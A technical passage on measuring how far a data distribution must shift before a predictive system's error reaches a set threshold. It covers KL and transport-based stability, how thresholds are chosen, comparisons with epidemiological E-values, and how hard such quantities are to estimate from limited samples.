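Here d is the squared distance between the inputs, or infinity if the correct answer changes. The parameter θ₁ sets the penalty for moving cases, and θ₂ sets the penalty for reweighting them. Stability at a threshold y is the smallest average penalty of any perturbation that brings the weighted average loss to y while keeping the average weight at 1.

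The penalties θ₁ and θ₂ determine how moving cases trades off against reweighting them. If θ₁ = θ₂, moving every case by a squared distance of 1 is penalized as much as a reweighting of 1 nat. Blanchet and colleagues vary the balance between the two while keeping 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant, at 5 in their experiments, so lowering one penalty raises the other.

The dual formula resembles the one for KL stability:

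stability = sup over h ≥ 0 of hy − θ₂ log E_P[exp(m_h(X)/θ₂)]

m_h(x) = sup over x′ of hℓ(x′) − θ₁d(x, x′)

The inner formula moves each case to the point x′ that maximizes h times the loss minus θ₁ times the distance moved. The outer formula then uses this maximum, m_h(x), in the way KL stability uses a loss. In the resulting worst distribution, at the best h, each case moves to its x′ and receives a weight in proportion to exp(m_h(x)/θ₂), so the cases that gain most weight are those whose loss is already high or can become high after a short move.

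If θ₁ goes to infinity, no point can move, so m_h(x) is just hℓ(x). Substituting λ = h/θ₂ then turns the formula into the constant θ₂ times the KL stability I(y). If θ₂ goes to infinity, the weights stay at 1, and the formula becomes θ₁ times the smallest transport distance that raises the average loss to y. In an example with two clouds of points, one for each class, the worst distribution put most of the weight on a few points near the classifier's boundary when moves were ruled out, and moved many points a long way when reweighting was ruled out. When θ₁ and θ₂ were both 0.4, the points moved moderately and the weight was less concentrated.

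This measure can also distinguish between two classifiers with the same error rate. With 0-1 loss, it depends on a correctly classified case only through the squared distance to the nearest input that the classifier would get wrong. Suppose two classifiers each err on 10% of cases, and the penalties for moving and reweighting cases are both 0.4. If the squared distance is 2 for every correct case of the first classifier, the smallest perturbation that raises its error to 30% only reweights cases, and its stability is 0.4 × 0.154 = 0.061. If the squared distance is only 0.1 for the second, the smallest such perturbation moves about 19% of all cases, and its stability is 0.008. Whether those short moves are realistic depends on what the distance means, which cannot be determined from the formula.

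For piecewise linear losses, standard optimisation software can solve the problem exactly. For neural networks, the inner search uses gradient steps and may miss the worst move. If it does, m_h(x) will be too small and the computed stability too high.

### Tests on income, insurance and COVID-19 data

Blanchet and colleagues tried the measure on three prediction tasks. The first two used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to predict whether a working Californian earned more than $50,000 and whether a low-income Californian under 65 had public health insurance. The third used records of 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil, from February to May 2020, to predict who would die.

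On each task they trained a small neural network in three ways: ordinary training; the adversarial method of Sinha and colleagues, which moves the training cases; and minimising a tilted loss, t log E_P[exp(ℓ/t)], which gives more weight to cases with a high loss. On the income data, both robust methods were markedly more stable than ordinary training. Adversarial training was the most stable when the stability measure put a low penalty on moving cases, and tilted training was the most stable when it put a low penalty on reweighting them. The insurance and COVID-19 data showed a similar pattern.

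This is a useful check that the measure works as intended, but the outcome was almost inevitable. Adversarial training prepares a network for the same moves that θ₁ penalizes, and the tilted loss is the KL formula with a fixed λ. The threshold for the income data was also extreme, at an average log loss of 3.0, where the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 5%. Robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to the other, so a developer needs to know which kind to expect before choosing a training method.

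To compute a stability value for a single feature, the analyst changes the distance so that only that feature can move, and any change to the others has infinite distance. A lower value means that the model depends more heavily on the feature. Blanchet and colleagues used an error threshold of 40%, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25. Their distance still allowed reweighting, which limits how high any value can be. For a model with an error rate of 18%, reweighting alone reaches the 40% threshold at a distance of about 0.033, so even a feature that the model ignores has a value no higher than about 0.033.

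On the income task, the neural network and a logistic regression were about equally accurate, at 82% and 83%, but the network was more sensitive to its inputs. Both were notably sensitive to the feature that records whether a person is American Indian. Blanchet and colleagues found that the network's accuracy fell from 82% overall to 72% for the worst-served racial group. Adversarial training that altered only the American Indian feature markedly improved accuracy for the worst-served group, and did better than training that altered all the racial features. On the insurance task, the American Indian feature was again the sensitive one and the two kinds of training ranked the same way, but the network was more accurate than the regression (71% against 67%) and less sensitive to its inputs.

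For COVID-19, both models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression was highly accurate for patients under 40 and for those 70 or over, but mainly because it tended to predict survival for the young and death for the old, whatever their symptoms. Its macro F1 score, which weights survivors and deaths equally, was much lower in these age groups. Training a separate model for each age group raised the scores substantially.

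These results are better evidence for the measure than the comparison of training methods is, because the gaps between groups were real and the researchers found them by examining the sensitive features. The 72% is uncertain, though. If a group makes up 1% of 5,000 test cases, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The ranking of features also depends on their scale. Recording age in decades instead of years makes the same change in age count a hundred times less toward the size of the shift. Moving one feature while holding the rest fixed can also produce combinations that no real person has. Bachoc and colleagues raised the same objection to editing cases.

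Liu, Li and colleagues have since extended the smallest-perturbation idea to language models in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*. They apply it to shifts such as a change in writing style or a subject that is rare in the training data.

### When the outcomes change

Limiting shifts to the core variables Z makes stability informative, but it assumes that the distribution of outcomes given Z does not change. Classifier C has infinite stability over Z, yet it would still reach the threshold if it moved to a city where outcomes given Z differ and it erred on 30% of every group.

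In tables of records about people, the outcome for given inputs often changes. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular data sets and found that this was the most common kind of shift, whereas most machine-learning research on distribution shift deals with changes in the inputs. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. For example, if a survey records people's jobs and education but not local wages, the same record can go with a high income in one state and a low one in another. In images, shifts in the inputs are more common, because people label a given picture consistently. Assuming fixed outcomes is therefore safer for photographs than for patient or census records.

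With data from both the old and the new setting, an analyst can measure how much of a loss in performance this assumption misses. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs a mix of inputs that both settings share, then splits the loss into three parts. The first comes from moving from the old inputs to the shared ones, the second from the change in outcomes on the shared inputs, and the third from moving from the shared inputs to the new ones. For classifier C in its new city, the whole loss would come from the change in outcomes. The method can show whether past failures came from changed outcomes, but an analyst who has only the old data cannot use it.

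Blanchet and colleagues' measure covers some of these changes. Moving a case doesn't change its outcome, but reweighting cases can change how often each outcome follows a given input. If θ₂ is infinite, reweighting is impossible and the outcomes stay fixed.

Unrestricted stability also covers shifts that change outcomes given Z. If C's error rate rises from 10% to 30% in every group and nothing else changes, the size of the shift is 0.154 nats, the same value that unrestricted stability gave for both classifiers. No reweighting can bring either classifier to 30% error with a smaller shift. An analyst can therefore report 0.154 nats as a lower bound on the shift needed to reach 30% error, even if outcomes given Z change, and use the core-variable values (infinite for C and 0.38 nats for D) to rank the two classifiers while outcomes given Z stay the same.

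## Setting the tolerable error level from domain knowledge

Classifier D's stability of 0.38 nats is the size of the shift that brings its error rate to 30%. That example used 30% as the limit without explaining why. A user can work out a limit from the consequences of mistakes or from the performance of an older system. Sometimes a regulator or a contract sets one.

### Break-even costs

Suppose a company uses a tool to approve orders. Compared with having no tool, a correct decision gains 100 dollars and a wrong one loses 250. At an error rate of y, the average gain per decision is 100(1 − y) − 250y, which is zero at

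y = 100/(100 + 250) = 28.6%

The tool loses money when its error rate is above 28.6%, so that is the threshold. If running the tool cost 15 dollars per decision, the threshold would fall to 85/350, or 24.3%.

The company may know the gain from a correct decision much better than the loss from a wrong one. The table gives the threshold for different values of that loss, along with the stability of a tool that currently errs on 10% of decisions, assuming the cases can be reweighted in any way.

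| Loss from a wrong decision (dollars) | Break-even error rate | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.3% | 0.201 |
| 250 | 28.6% | 0.135 |
| 400 | 20.0% | 0.044 |
| 900 | 10.0% | 0 |

If the company knows only that a mistake costs between 200 and 400 dollars, the threshold varies by 13 percentage points and the stability by a factor of more than four. Stability grows roughly with the square of the gap between the current error rate and the threshold, so a small uncertainty about costs matters most when the gap is narrow.

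An error rate works as a threshold only if all mistakes do about the same harm. A missed case of sepsis usually does far more harm than a false alarm, so the hospital can instead let R be the net harm in each case, counting benefits as negative harm, and set the threshold y to zero.

The tolerable error level can also be set for one kind of decision at a time. If, hypothetically, the benefit of a correct sepsis alarm is four times the harm of a false one, the benefits and harms of responding to alarms are equal when 20% of them are correct. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 26% of alarms were correct in Oregon and 20% in Cleveland. Under this assumption, the alarm would have a net benefit in Oregon but not in Cleveland.

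### The older system as a benchmark

A new system should usually do better than the one it replaces, so the old system's error rate is a natural threshold. However, a shift that raises the new system's error rate may also raise the old one's.

Suppose model A, which errs on 5% of a large group and 30% of a small one, replaces a model with error rates of 10% and 35%. When the small group is 20% of the population, the old model's average error rate is 15%. Model A's average reaches 15% after a shift of only 0.10 nats, which doubles the small group's share. But the old model's average would then be 20%. Because model A is better in both groups, no change in their shares could make the replacement a mistake.

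To avoid this problem, the analyst can let R be the new system's loss minus the old system's loss on the same case, and set the threshold to zero. Stability is then the size of the smallest shift that makes the new system no better than the old one. Model A's stability is infinite if only the groups' shares can change. This approach requires running both systems on the same cases, which is easy for two predictive models but harder for two ways of running a hospital ward.

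### Limits from regulators

Some fields have published limits on error. For example, for pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger or ear and estimate the oxygen in the blood, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document lists an acceptable root-mean-square error for each type of sensor.

To use such a limit as a threshold, the analyst sets R to the squared error of a reading and y to the square of the limit. The limit applies to an average over the people tested, so whether a device meets it can depend on who they are. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a non-binding draft on how manufacturers should test and label the devices, responds partly to concerns that skin pigmentation affects their accuracy.

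A hypothetical device shows what a stability radius could add to such a test. Its root-mean-square error is 4 percentage points for the 20% of participants with darker skin and 2 points for the other 80%. The average squared error is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4, so the overall error is 2.5 points, and the device passes if the limit is 3. It would fail if people with darker skin made up 42% of patients, a shift of 0.12 nats. Many hospitals could have such a mix of patients, and the test result alone would not show that the device exceeds the limit there.

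### Choosing a subpopulation share instead

A user with no specific error limit in mind may still know which groups a system has to serve. The warfarin example bases its 5% share α on the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. Li and colleagues also advise considering the amount of data. The warfarin data cover 4,788 patients, so a 5% share is about 240 people, and a much smaller share would leave too few to measure the error well.

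The group of older patients determines only the size of the subpopulation. The worst-case calculation selects the 5% of patients with the highest predicted error, based on any combination of the recorded characteristics, and these may be quite different people. For all four models that Li and colleagues tested, the loss on small subpopulations was much higher than average, reaching up to six times the average at 5%. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a typical error on that scale was up to about 2.4 times as large. A clinician still needs a threshold to decide whether this is acceptable.

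If the analyst cares only about the older patients of each race, it is simpler to measure the model's error on each of those groups. The 5% share is useful because it also covers groups the analyst didn't list. It covers a clinic where every patient belongs to the smallest listed group as well, since that group makes up 5% of the population.

The choice of group is partly arbitrary. Raising the age limit from 50 to 70 would make the smallest group smaller and the test stricter. For users who can't settle on one share, Li and colleagues also define a weighted average of the worst-case losses at several shares, but users must then choose the weights.

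### Are thresholds easier to set than radii?

Namkoong and colleagues prefer error thresholds to radii because users can base them on past data and knowledge of their field. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) takes a similar view. Its method looks for subgroups whose accuracy has changed between two settings, and the user chooses the minimum subgroup size and the minimum change that matter. The paper describes both minimums as intuitive but specific to the field.

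The break-even example supports this view, because a manager who knows the cost of a mistake can calculate a threshold in one line, but no similar calculation produces a radius.

The published demonstrations of stability are weaker support because their thresholds did not come from costs or requirements. In a queueing problem, Namkoong and colleagues set the threshold at 3,721, about twice the average cost of the policy with the lowest average cost. For predicting doctor visits, they set it at roughly 45%, about three times the boosted trees' error rate of 14.87%. By the break-even formula, a 45% threshold suits a user who loses only about 1.2 times as much from a wrong prediction as they gain from a right one, and few people would keep a yes-or-no predictor that was wrong so often.

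These multiples were sensible because a threshold based on the system with the best average favours that system, which makes a finding that it is less stable more convincing. But "twice the average" is a convention, like a 95% confidence level for a radius, and the demonstrations don't show that a real operator could easily name a limit.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) sets a limit in another way that doesn't use domain knowledge. It tests methods for detecting when a shift harms a model for tabular data, and counts a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points. That figure is √(ln 20/1,280), a drop that chance would exceed at most 5% of the time with 1,280 test cases. With a hundred times as many cases, the limit would be 0.48 points. This limit is a good test of whether a drop is real, but a hospital would also need to know whether a drop of that size harms patients.

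### When is a stability value large?

Once the user has set a loss threshold, the analysis returns the system's stability in nats, and someone has to decide whether it is high enough. Gupta and Rothenhäusler treat an s-value above 0.6 as a warning, which corresponds to a stability below 0.51 nats. Stability is that low exactly when the system's worst-case loss within a radius of 0.51 nats is above the threshold, so a user who applies this rule is still choosing a radius.

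This radius is large, about 20 times the shift in sepsis rates between Oregon and Cleveland. If any reweighting is possible, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case error of 50% at this radius, so it fails the rule at every threshold below 50%. To pass at the company's threshold of 28.6%, a classifier would need an error rate of about 2.2% or less.

The figure of 0.6 comes from Gupta and Rothenhäusler's own experience. *The s-value* also gives the more general advice to judge a value by the shift one expects. This advice is sound, but the user still has to decide how much shift to expect, which setting a threshold was supposed to avoid.

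A hospital that has a single alarm and has to decide whether to switch it on needs a cut-off for tolerable error, even if an operator who only has to rank two systems does not.

A ranking can also change with the threshold, as it did for systems A and B. Namkoong and colleagues therefore plot stability over a range of thresholds, and suggest that analysts record any thresholds at which the ranking changes so that others can consider them. Their plot for the queueing problem covers thresholds from 3,000 to 4,000. The average costs were 1,862 for a neural-network policy, 1,929 for a simple priority rule and 2,346 for serving jobs in order of arrival.

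At a threshold of 1,929, the priority rule has no stability, while the neural network has some. At 3,721, the priority rule is more stable, so the ranking must reverse somewhere in between. An operator who now serves jobs in order of arrival might well set the threshold at 2,346, but the plot does not show which policy is more stable there. A more useful curve would start at the lowest average cost.

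One can also compare the stability value with past shifts, as when setting a radius. Ordinary variation within one site can serve as a lower reference point. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examines a tumour classification model and compares batches of data from two outside sites with a baseline from the site where the model is in use. If a system's stability value were no larger than the usual differences between batches at its own site, the system could fail without any change in conditions that staff would notice.

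### The precedent of hidden confounding

Epidemiologists have faced the same problem for decades. If people who take a drug have more of some illness, the drug may be the cause, or the link may come from a hidden confounder, a factor that affects both who takes the drug and who falls ill. Researchers can't measure a factor that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the whole link.

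Cornfield and colleagues made this argument about smoking in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. If smoking were harmless and some hidden factor caused the difference, that factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. The ratio of cancer rates would equal the ratio of the factor's frequencies if only people with the factor developed cancer, and it would be smaller if other people developed cancer too. For heavy smokers the risk ratio was about 60, so a factor present in 2% of non-smokers would have to be present in 120% of heavy smokers, which is impossible.

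VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*, turned this kind of argument into a number called the E-value. Suppose that a confounder multiplies the risk of illness by at most b, and that its frequency differs between the exposed and unexposed groups by a factor of at most a. It can then inflate the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most ab/(a + b − 1). The E-value is the common value of a and b at which this factor equals the observed risk ratio, RR:

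E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Like a stability radius, the E-value measures the smallest disturbance that would overturn a result. The problem itself sets the threshold, because a risk ratio of 1 means no effect. The hard part is judging whether a given E-value is large.

Known risk factors can help set the tolerable error level. *Causality or confounding?* (2024) describes a meta-analysis in which women who took antidepressants had 1.41 times the risk of miscarriage, which gives an E-value of 2.17. Alcohol's links to antidepressants and to miscarriage are both stronger than that, so the researchers concluded that alcohol could explain the finding. An E-value of 2 is better evidence for an effect on deaths from all causes than for an effect on suicide, because several known factors raise the risk of suicide five- or tenfold.

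VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, give no general cut-offs. They advise comparing an E-value with the strongest associations among the study's measured variables, or with earlier studies that measured the missing variable. *How to report E-values for meta-analyses* discusses a proposal to use one measured variable as a "reference confounder". *An application of the Causal Roadmap in two safety monitoring case studies* (2023) reports the smallest bias that would cancel a finding, and explains that such a bias can be expressed as a multiple of the correction already made by adjusting for the measured confounders.

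An analyst can put a stability value on a similar scale. The company's tool has a stability of 0.135 nats, so it could withstand any shift up to about 5.6 times the size of the one between Oregon's and Cleveland's sepsis rates. If records exist of past shifts in the company's own orders, an analyst would use those instead.

### What went wrong with E-values

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 516 E-values in 87 papers. Only 19 of the papers related the values to the strength of confounding expected in their field. The median E-value was 1.88 where the researchers thought confounding probably affected the result and 1.82 where they thought it probably did not, so the E-value seems to have had little influence on their judgement.

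VanderWeele and Mathur point to a more encouraging result in the same data. The median E-value for the edge of the confidence interval was 1.49 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to matter and 1.28 where they thought it was likely to, although nobody tested the difference formally. They also note that 52 of the 69 comparison papers, which had no E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. But they suspect that researchers tend to report E-values when they are large and leave them out otherwise. An analyst could abuse stability in the same way by choosing the threshold after seeing the whole curve, so the analyst should set the threshold first.

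*Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (Ioannidis, Tan and Blum, 2019) argues that an E-value adds no information because it always rises with the estimated effect. Nearly the same objection applies to stability, since the company's 0.135 nats is just another way of writing "10% error". The objection no longer applies when the analyst restricts the shift to core variables.

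Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, tested whether comparisons with real confounders are informative. They used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether anti-inflammatory drugs are linked to later psychiatric diagnoses. For the test, they assumed that 14 recorded variables were the only confounders. Before adjusting for these variables, they found a risk ratio of 1.24 and an E-value of 1.79. Adjusting for all 14 lowered the risk ratio to 1.15, so confounding had inflated it by only about 7%.

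Yet the 14 variables together were far stronger than the E-value of 1.79 required. Their association was 9.93 with drug use and 261 with psychiatric diagnoses. Anyone comparing these figures with the E-value would have concluded that confounding could easily explain the whole result, when it explained little. The E-value is based on the most bias that a confounder of a given strength can cause, and real confounders often cause much less.

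Past shifts have the same limitation when used as benchmarks for stability. A shift larger than the stability value may not bring the error rate to the threshold, because the effect depends on which cases become more common. For example, if model A's small group disappeared, the shift would measure 0.22 nats, more than twice the model's stability of 0.10 nats at a threshold of 15%, but the error rate would fall to 5%. A hospital that finds past shifts larger than its alarm's stability therefore has a reason to investigate, but no proof that the alarm would have failed.

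Evaluators can examine the smallest harmful shift itself, and not only its size. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (2023) favours measures of bias with a direct practical meaning, which specialists can judge from their knowledge of the subject. The exponential tilt makes this possible for stability. For model A, "0.10 nats" means that the small group grows from 20% to 40% of the population, and a doctor or a planner can say whether that might happen. Without core variables, the description is much less useful, because for a classifier it is only that wrong predictions become more common.

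## Estimating tail performance from limited data

Most examples so far gave the cost distribution P in full. An analyst usually has only n observed costs, R₁ to Rₙ, and has to work out what would happen if the highest-cost cases, which have the fewest observations, became more common.

### The plug-in estimator

The dual formula for stability has one unknown in it, the average of exp(λR) under P. Namkoong and colleagues replace it with the average over the sample:

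estimate of I(y) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of λy − log[(exp(λR₁) + … + exp(λRₙ))/n]

The computation takes three steps:

1. Pick a value of λ and weight each observed cost in proportion to exp(λR).
2. Compute the weighted average cost. If it is below y, raise λ, and if it is above y, lower λ, until the two are equal.
3. Put this λ into the formula.

For example, five observed delays of 4, 6, 10, 12 and 18 minutes average 10 minutes. With a threshold of 14 minutes, the weighted average reaches the threshold at λ = 0.163, where the 18-minute delay has 53% of the weight instead of 20%. The estimated stability is 0.32 nats.

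Physicists use the same estimator, and in their work I(y) can stand for an entropy. *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (2014) notes that the sample average is a finite sum of exponentials, so it is finite and smooth at every λ. This makes the search easy but hides heavy tails. Lognormal delays have a true stability of zero at every threshold, yet any sample gives a positive estimate at thresholds above the sample's mean delay.

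The estimate is also too high on average, for any distribution. The logarithm is concave, so the log of a sample average tends to fall below the log of the true average, and the formula subtracts this log. Choosing the best λ on the same data adds to the error. A small sample therefore tends to make a system look more stable than it is.

Namkoong and colleagues compare the plug-in estimate with a version that first smooths the sample by replacing each cost with a narrow bell curve of width h. They report much larger errors for the smoothed version, which is surprising because smoothing adds only λ²h²/2 to the log average, about 0.001 in their example with exponential costs. The numerical computation may explain the gap. Smoothing adds no information about the tail. It makes the estimate finite above the largest observed cost, but the value there depends mostly on h.

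### The ceiling at log n

If the threshold y exceeds the largest loss in the sample, no reweighting of the sample can raise the average loss to y, and the plug-in estimate is infinite. Otherwise, putting all the weight on the case with the largest loss is enough to reach y. That shift has size log n, so the estimate is at most log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 cases and 11.5 nats for 100,000.

An exponentially distributed cost has a true stability of 6.7 nats at a threshold of ten times its average. In about 96% of samples of 1,000 cases, no cost reaches that threshold, so the estimate is infinite. In the other 4%, the estimate is at most 6.9 nats. An infinite estimate here means only that the sample contains no case bad enough, and a finite estimate near 6.9 nats depends on one or two cases.

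### How fast the error shrinks

Suppose that costs are non-negative and that high costs become rare roughly exponentially, as with a gamma distribution. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable error in I(y) shrinks as

n to the power −min(1/2, α/(σy))

Here σ is the rate at which the tail falls, so the probability of a cost above t is roughly exp(−σt), and the average of exp(λR) becomes infinite when λ reaches σ. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, describes the shape of the tail and is unrelated to the population share α in CVaR. The result covers distributions roughly between a gamma distribution with shape α and an exponential distribution, both with rate σ. A lower α allows distributions that are harder to estimate.

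An exponent of 1/2 is the usual rate for a sample average and means that cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data. The table covers higher thresholds for α = 0.75 and σ = 1, omitting logarithmic factors.

| Threshold y | Exponent | Extra data for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 100 times |
| 2 | 0.375 | 460 times |
| 3 | 0.25 | 10,000 times |
| 6 | 0.125 | 100 million times |

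The ordinary rate ends at y = 1.5, where σy = 2α. Only the product σy matters. For an exponential cost, σy is the ratio of the threshold to the average cost, so doubling the threshold has the same effect as halving every cost. A larger σ makes the tail fall faster, so costs near a fixed threshold are rarer and estimation is harder.

The slowdown comes from the exponential average. A sample average has the ordinary error rate if its terms have finite variance, but the variance of exp(λR) depends on the average of exp(2λR), which is infinite once 2λ reaches σ. For an exponentially distributed cost, the best λ is σ − 1/y, which exceeds σ/2 when the threshold y exceeds twice the average cost. Above that threshold, a few enormous terms dominate the sample average, and most samples contain too few of them.

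More generally, if exp(λR) has finite moments only up to some order β between 1 and 2, the error shrinks about as n^(1/β − 1). For an exponential cost at three times the average, β = 1.5 and the error shrinks as n^(−1/3). For the harder gamma shape, the best λ is σ − α/y, so β = σ/(σ − α/y) and the exponent is −α/(σy).

Namkoong and colleagues also ran simulations with exponential costs and samples of up to about 40,000. The error was larger, and fell more slowly, when the threshold was 2.2 times the average cost than when it was 1.8 times.

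### Why no other estimator does better

No method can avoid the slow rate. The proof uses two distributions that have almost the same shape up to a high cost x₀ but different tails beyond it. Namkoong and colleagues choose x₀ so that a cost above it has a probability of about 1/n, which puts x₀ near (log n)/σ. Many samples of n cases then contain no cost above x₀, and no method can reliably tell which distribution produced such a sample.

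The two stabilities still differ because the tilt gives so much weight to costs beyond x₀. These costs have probability about exp(−σx₀), which the tilt multiplies by about exp(λx₀). With λ = σ − α/y, the product is exp(−αx₀/y), or n^(−α/(σy)). For n = 1,000, α = 0.75, σ = 1 and y = 3, this is 0.18, so costs that occur about once in 1,000 cases can change the exponential average by roughly 18%. Any estimate computed from the sample must be far from at least one of the two true values.

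These theorems describe very large samples, and their constants are of little use at ordinary sizes. In the same example, the lower bound as stated requires more than about 10^17 cases to guarantee that the estimator fails at least a quarter of the time. The logarithmic factor in the upper bound is about 2,000 at n = 1,000. Analysts can conclude from the theorems that high thresholds need far more data than low ones, but shouldn't use them to compute a margin of error.

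The theorems also assume that σ is known. If σ could be either of just two slightly different values, the error would shrink no faster than 1/log n. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 cases to a million.

### Light tails

If the tail falls faster than any exponential, as with a normal cost or one that has a maximum, exp(λR) has a finite variance at every λ. Namkoong and colleagues show that the ordinary rate then applies, as long as there is a fixed limit on the λ needed to reach the threshold. The constant can still be enormous. For a normal cost and a threshold k standard deviations above the mean, the standard error of the plug-in estimate in large samples is

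√((exp(k²) − 1)/n)

System A's delays have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, which gives the following sample sizes.

| Threshold (minutes) | Stability (nats) | Cases needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.5 | 690 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 1,300 |
| 22 | 4.5 | 40,000 |
| 26 | 8.0 | 14 million |

An operator with a few thousand records can estimate the first two values well but has little hope of estimating the last. Someone who knew the delays were normally distributed could compute all four from the mean and standard deviation, which take much less data to estimate. However, the answer at 26 minutes would then come from the assumed bell curve, since the records would contain almost no delays that long. Namkoong and colleagues avoid such assumptions because these assumptions also limit the shifts under consideration.

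### Worst-case losses depend on the same rare cases

Setting a radius instead of a threshold has the same problem, because the dual formula for W(ρ) over a KL ball contains the same exponential average. The plug-in estimate of W(ρ) can never exceed the largest observed cost, and it equals that cost at any radius of log n or more.

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 cases, and its loss is 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise. About 90% of samples of 1,000 cases contain no failure. In these samples, the estimated worst-case loss is zero at every radius, and the estimated stability is infinite at every positive threshold. In fact, a shift of 0.5 nats can raise the failure rate to 8.6%. An analyst would get a falsely reassuring answer from such a sample whether they set a radius of 0.5 nats or a threshold of 8.6%.

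The type of uncertainty set makes more difference, because some sets let a rare event become much more common than others do.

| Uncertainty set | Highest failure rate, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|
| Subpopulations of at least 61% | 0.016% |
| Chi-squared radius of 1 | 1.0% |
| KL radius of 0.5 nats | 8.6% |

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) derives a general rate for losses with a fixed maximum and f-divergences in which f(t) grows like t^k, with k > 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable error in the worst-case loss shrinks as n^(−1/max(2, k/(k − 1))), where n is the sample size. Chi-squared divergence has k = 2 and keeps the ordinary n^(−1/2) rate. Cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times the data at k = 1.5 and 100,000 times at k = 1.25.

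Their lower bound uses a loss like the one in the example, which is nearly always zero and occasionally at its maximum. When f grows more slowly, a smaller divergence is enough to make the rare event common, so the worst-case expected loss depends more on a probability too small to estimate. Their rate does not cover KL divergence, which is the limit as k falls to 1. Applying the same argument to a KL ball of fixed radius gives an error of order 1/log n, even though the loss is bounded.

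The ordinary rate for stability under light tails is consistent with this, because the limit on λ excludes events that are too rare. Duchi and Namkoong add that these are worst cases over many possible distributions. For one fixed distribution that meets certain smoothness conditions, the parameters of a robustly trained model converge at the ordinary rate.

CVaR is easier to estimate, because no case can become more than 1/α times as common. The estimate averages the αn largest losses, so with α = 5% and n = 1,000 it uses 50 cases. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for losses between 0 and B, the estimate is too low on average by at most about B/√(αn). In training, the variance of the gradient also shrinks as 1/(αn). Both results support treating αn as the effective sample size. For system A with 1,000 delays,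 the standard error is 0.13 minutes for the mean and 0.31 minutes for the CVaR at 5%.

Levy and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any training algorithm needs on the order of 1/(αε²) loss evaluations to find a model whose CVaR is within ε of the best possible. Their method achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Halving the share α therefore doubles the number of evaluations needed, but the number still grows as 1/ε². In their image-recognition experiments, the bias was negligible even in batches of ten cases, much smaller than the bias bound guarantees.

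The certified subpopulation size α* uses the same uncertainty set as CVaR and also avoids the exponential average. A user who prefers to set a threshold can therefore make estimation easier by measuring shift with the largest likelihood ratio instead of KL divergence.

### Estimating conditional risk in two stages

When only the core variables Z can shift, the analyst also has to estimate the conditional risk μ(Z). For example, a hospital can observe whether its model was wrong about a particular patient, but it has to estimate how often the model is wrong about patients with the same record.

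Li and colleagues split the data in two. They train a second model on the first part to predict the loss from Z, using any machine-learning method that minimises squared error. They then use this risk model to predict the conditional risk of each case in the second part, and average the highest α fraction of the predictions. This gives a plug-in estimate of the worst-case loss, and any systematic error in the risk model carries over to it.

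The correction takes the cases in the second part of the data that the risk model places in the worst α, averages their observed loss minus their predicted loss, and adds the result to the estimate. Suppose the second part has 1,000 cases and α is 20%. The risk model predicts an average error rate of 24% for the worst 200 cases, but the original model was wrong on 60 of them, or 30%. The correction adds 6 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 30%.

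The corrected estimate is in effect the average observed loss of the group that the risk model selects. The model therefore needs to select the right cases but no longer needs to predict the right level of loss. Selection mistakes do less harm, because the cases wrongly included or left out tend to have risks close to the cut-off. Li and colleagues call the remaining error second-order, meaning that it depends on products of small errors.

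The estimate can still be too low. The chosen group is a real subpopulation of about the required size, so its expected loss can exceed that of the worst subpopulation only slightly, because of the small mismatch in size. If the risk model misses a pattern entirely, the correction cannot recover it.

Splitting the data keeps the risk model from being tested on the data used to fit it. To avoid wasting half the sample, Li and colleagues divide it into several folds, hold out each fold in turn for evaluation, and average the results. They prove that a confidence interval based on the estimated standard error then has the right coverage in large samples, provided the risk model's largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the sample size. The risk model can therefore improve more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

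The theorem also requires conditional risks to vary continuously around the cut-off. It therefore doesn't cover simple cases like classifier D, where everyone belongs to one of two groups, but in those cases the analyst can measure each group's error directly.

Li and colleagues also give finite-sample bounds, which grow in proportion to 1/α. One version depends on the risk model's error on new data instead of its complexity, so it can still be informative when the risk model is a large neural network.

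Predicted risks vary less than losses, and some of this smoothing is correct because μ(Z) is an average. But Li and colleagues warn that a risk model can also underestimate the extreme losses the method is meant to find. In their study of satellite-image classifiers, this seemed to affect some classifiers more than others, which could distort a ranking.

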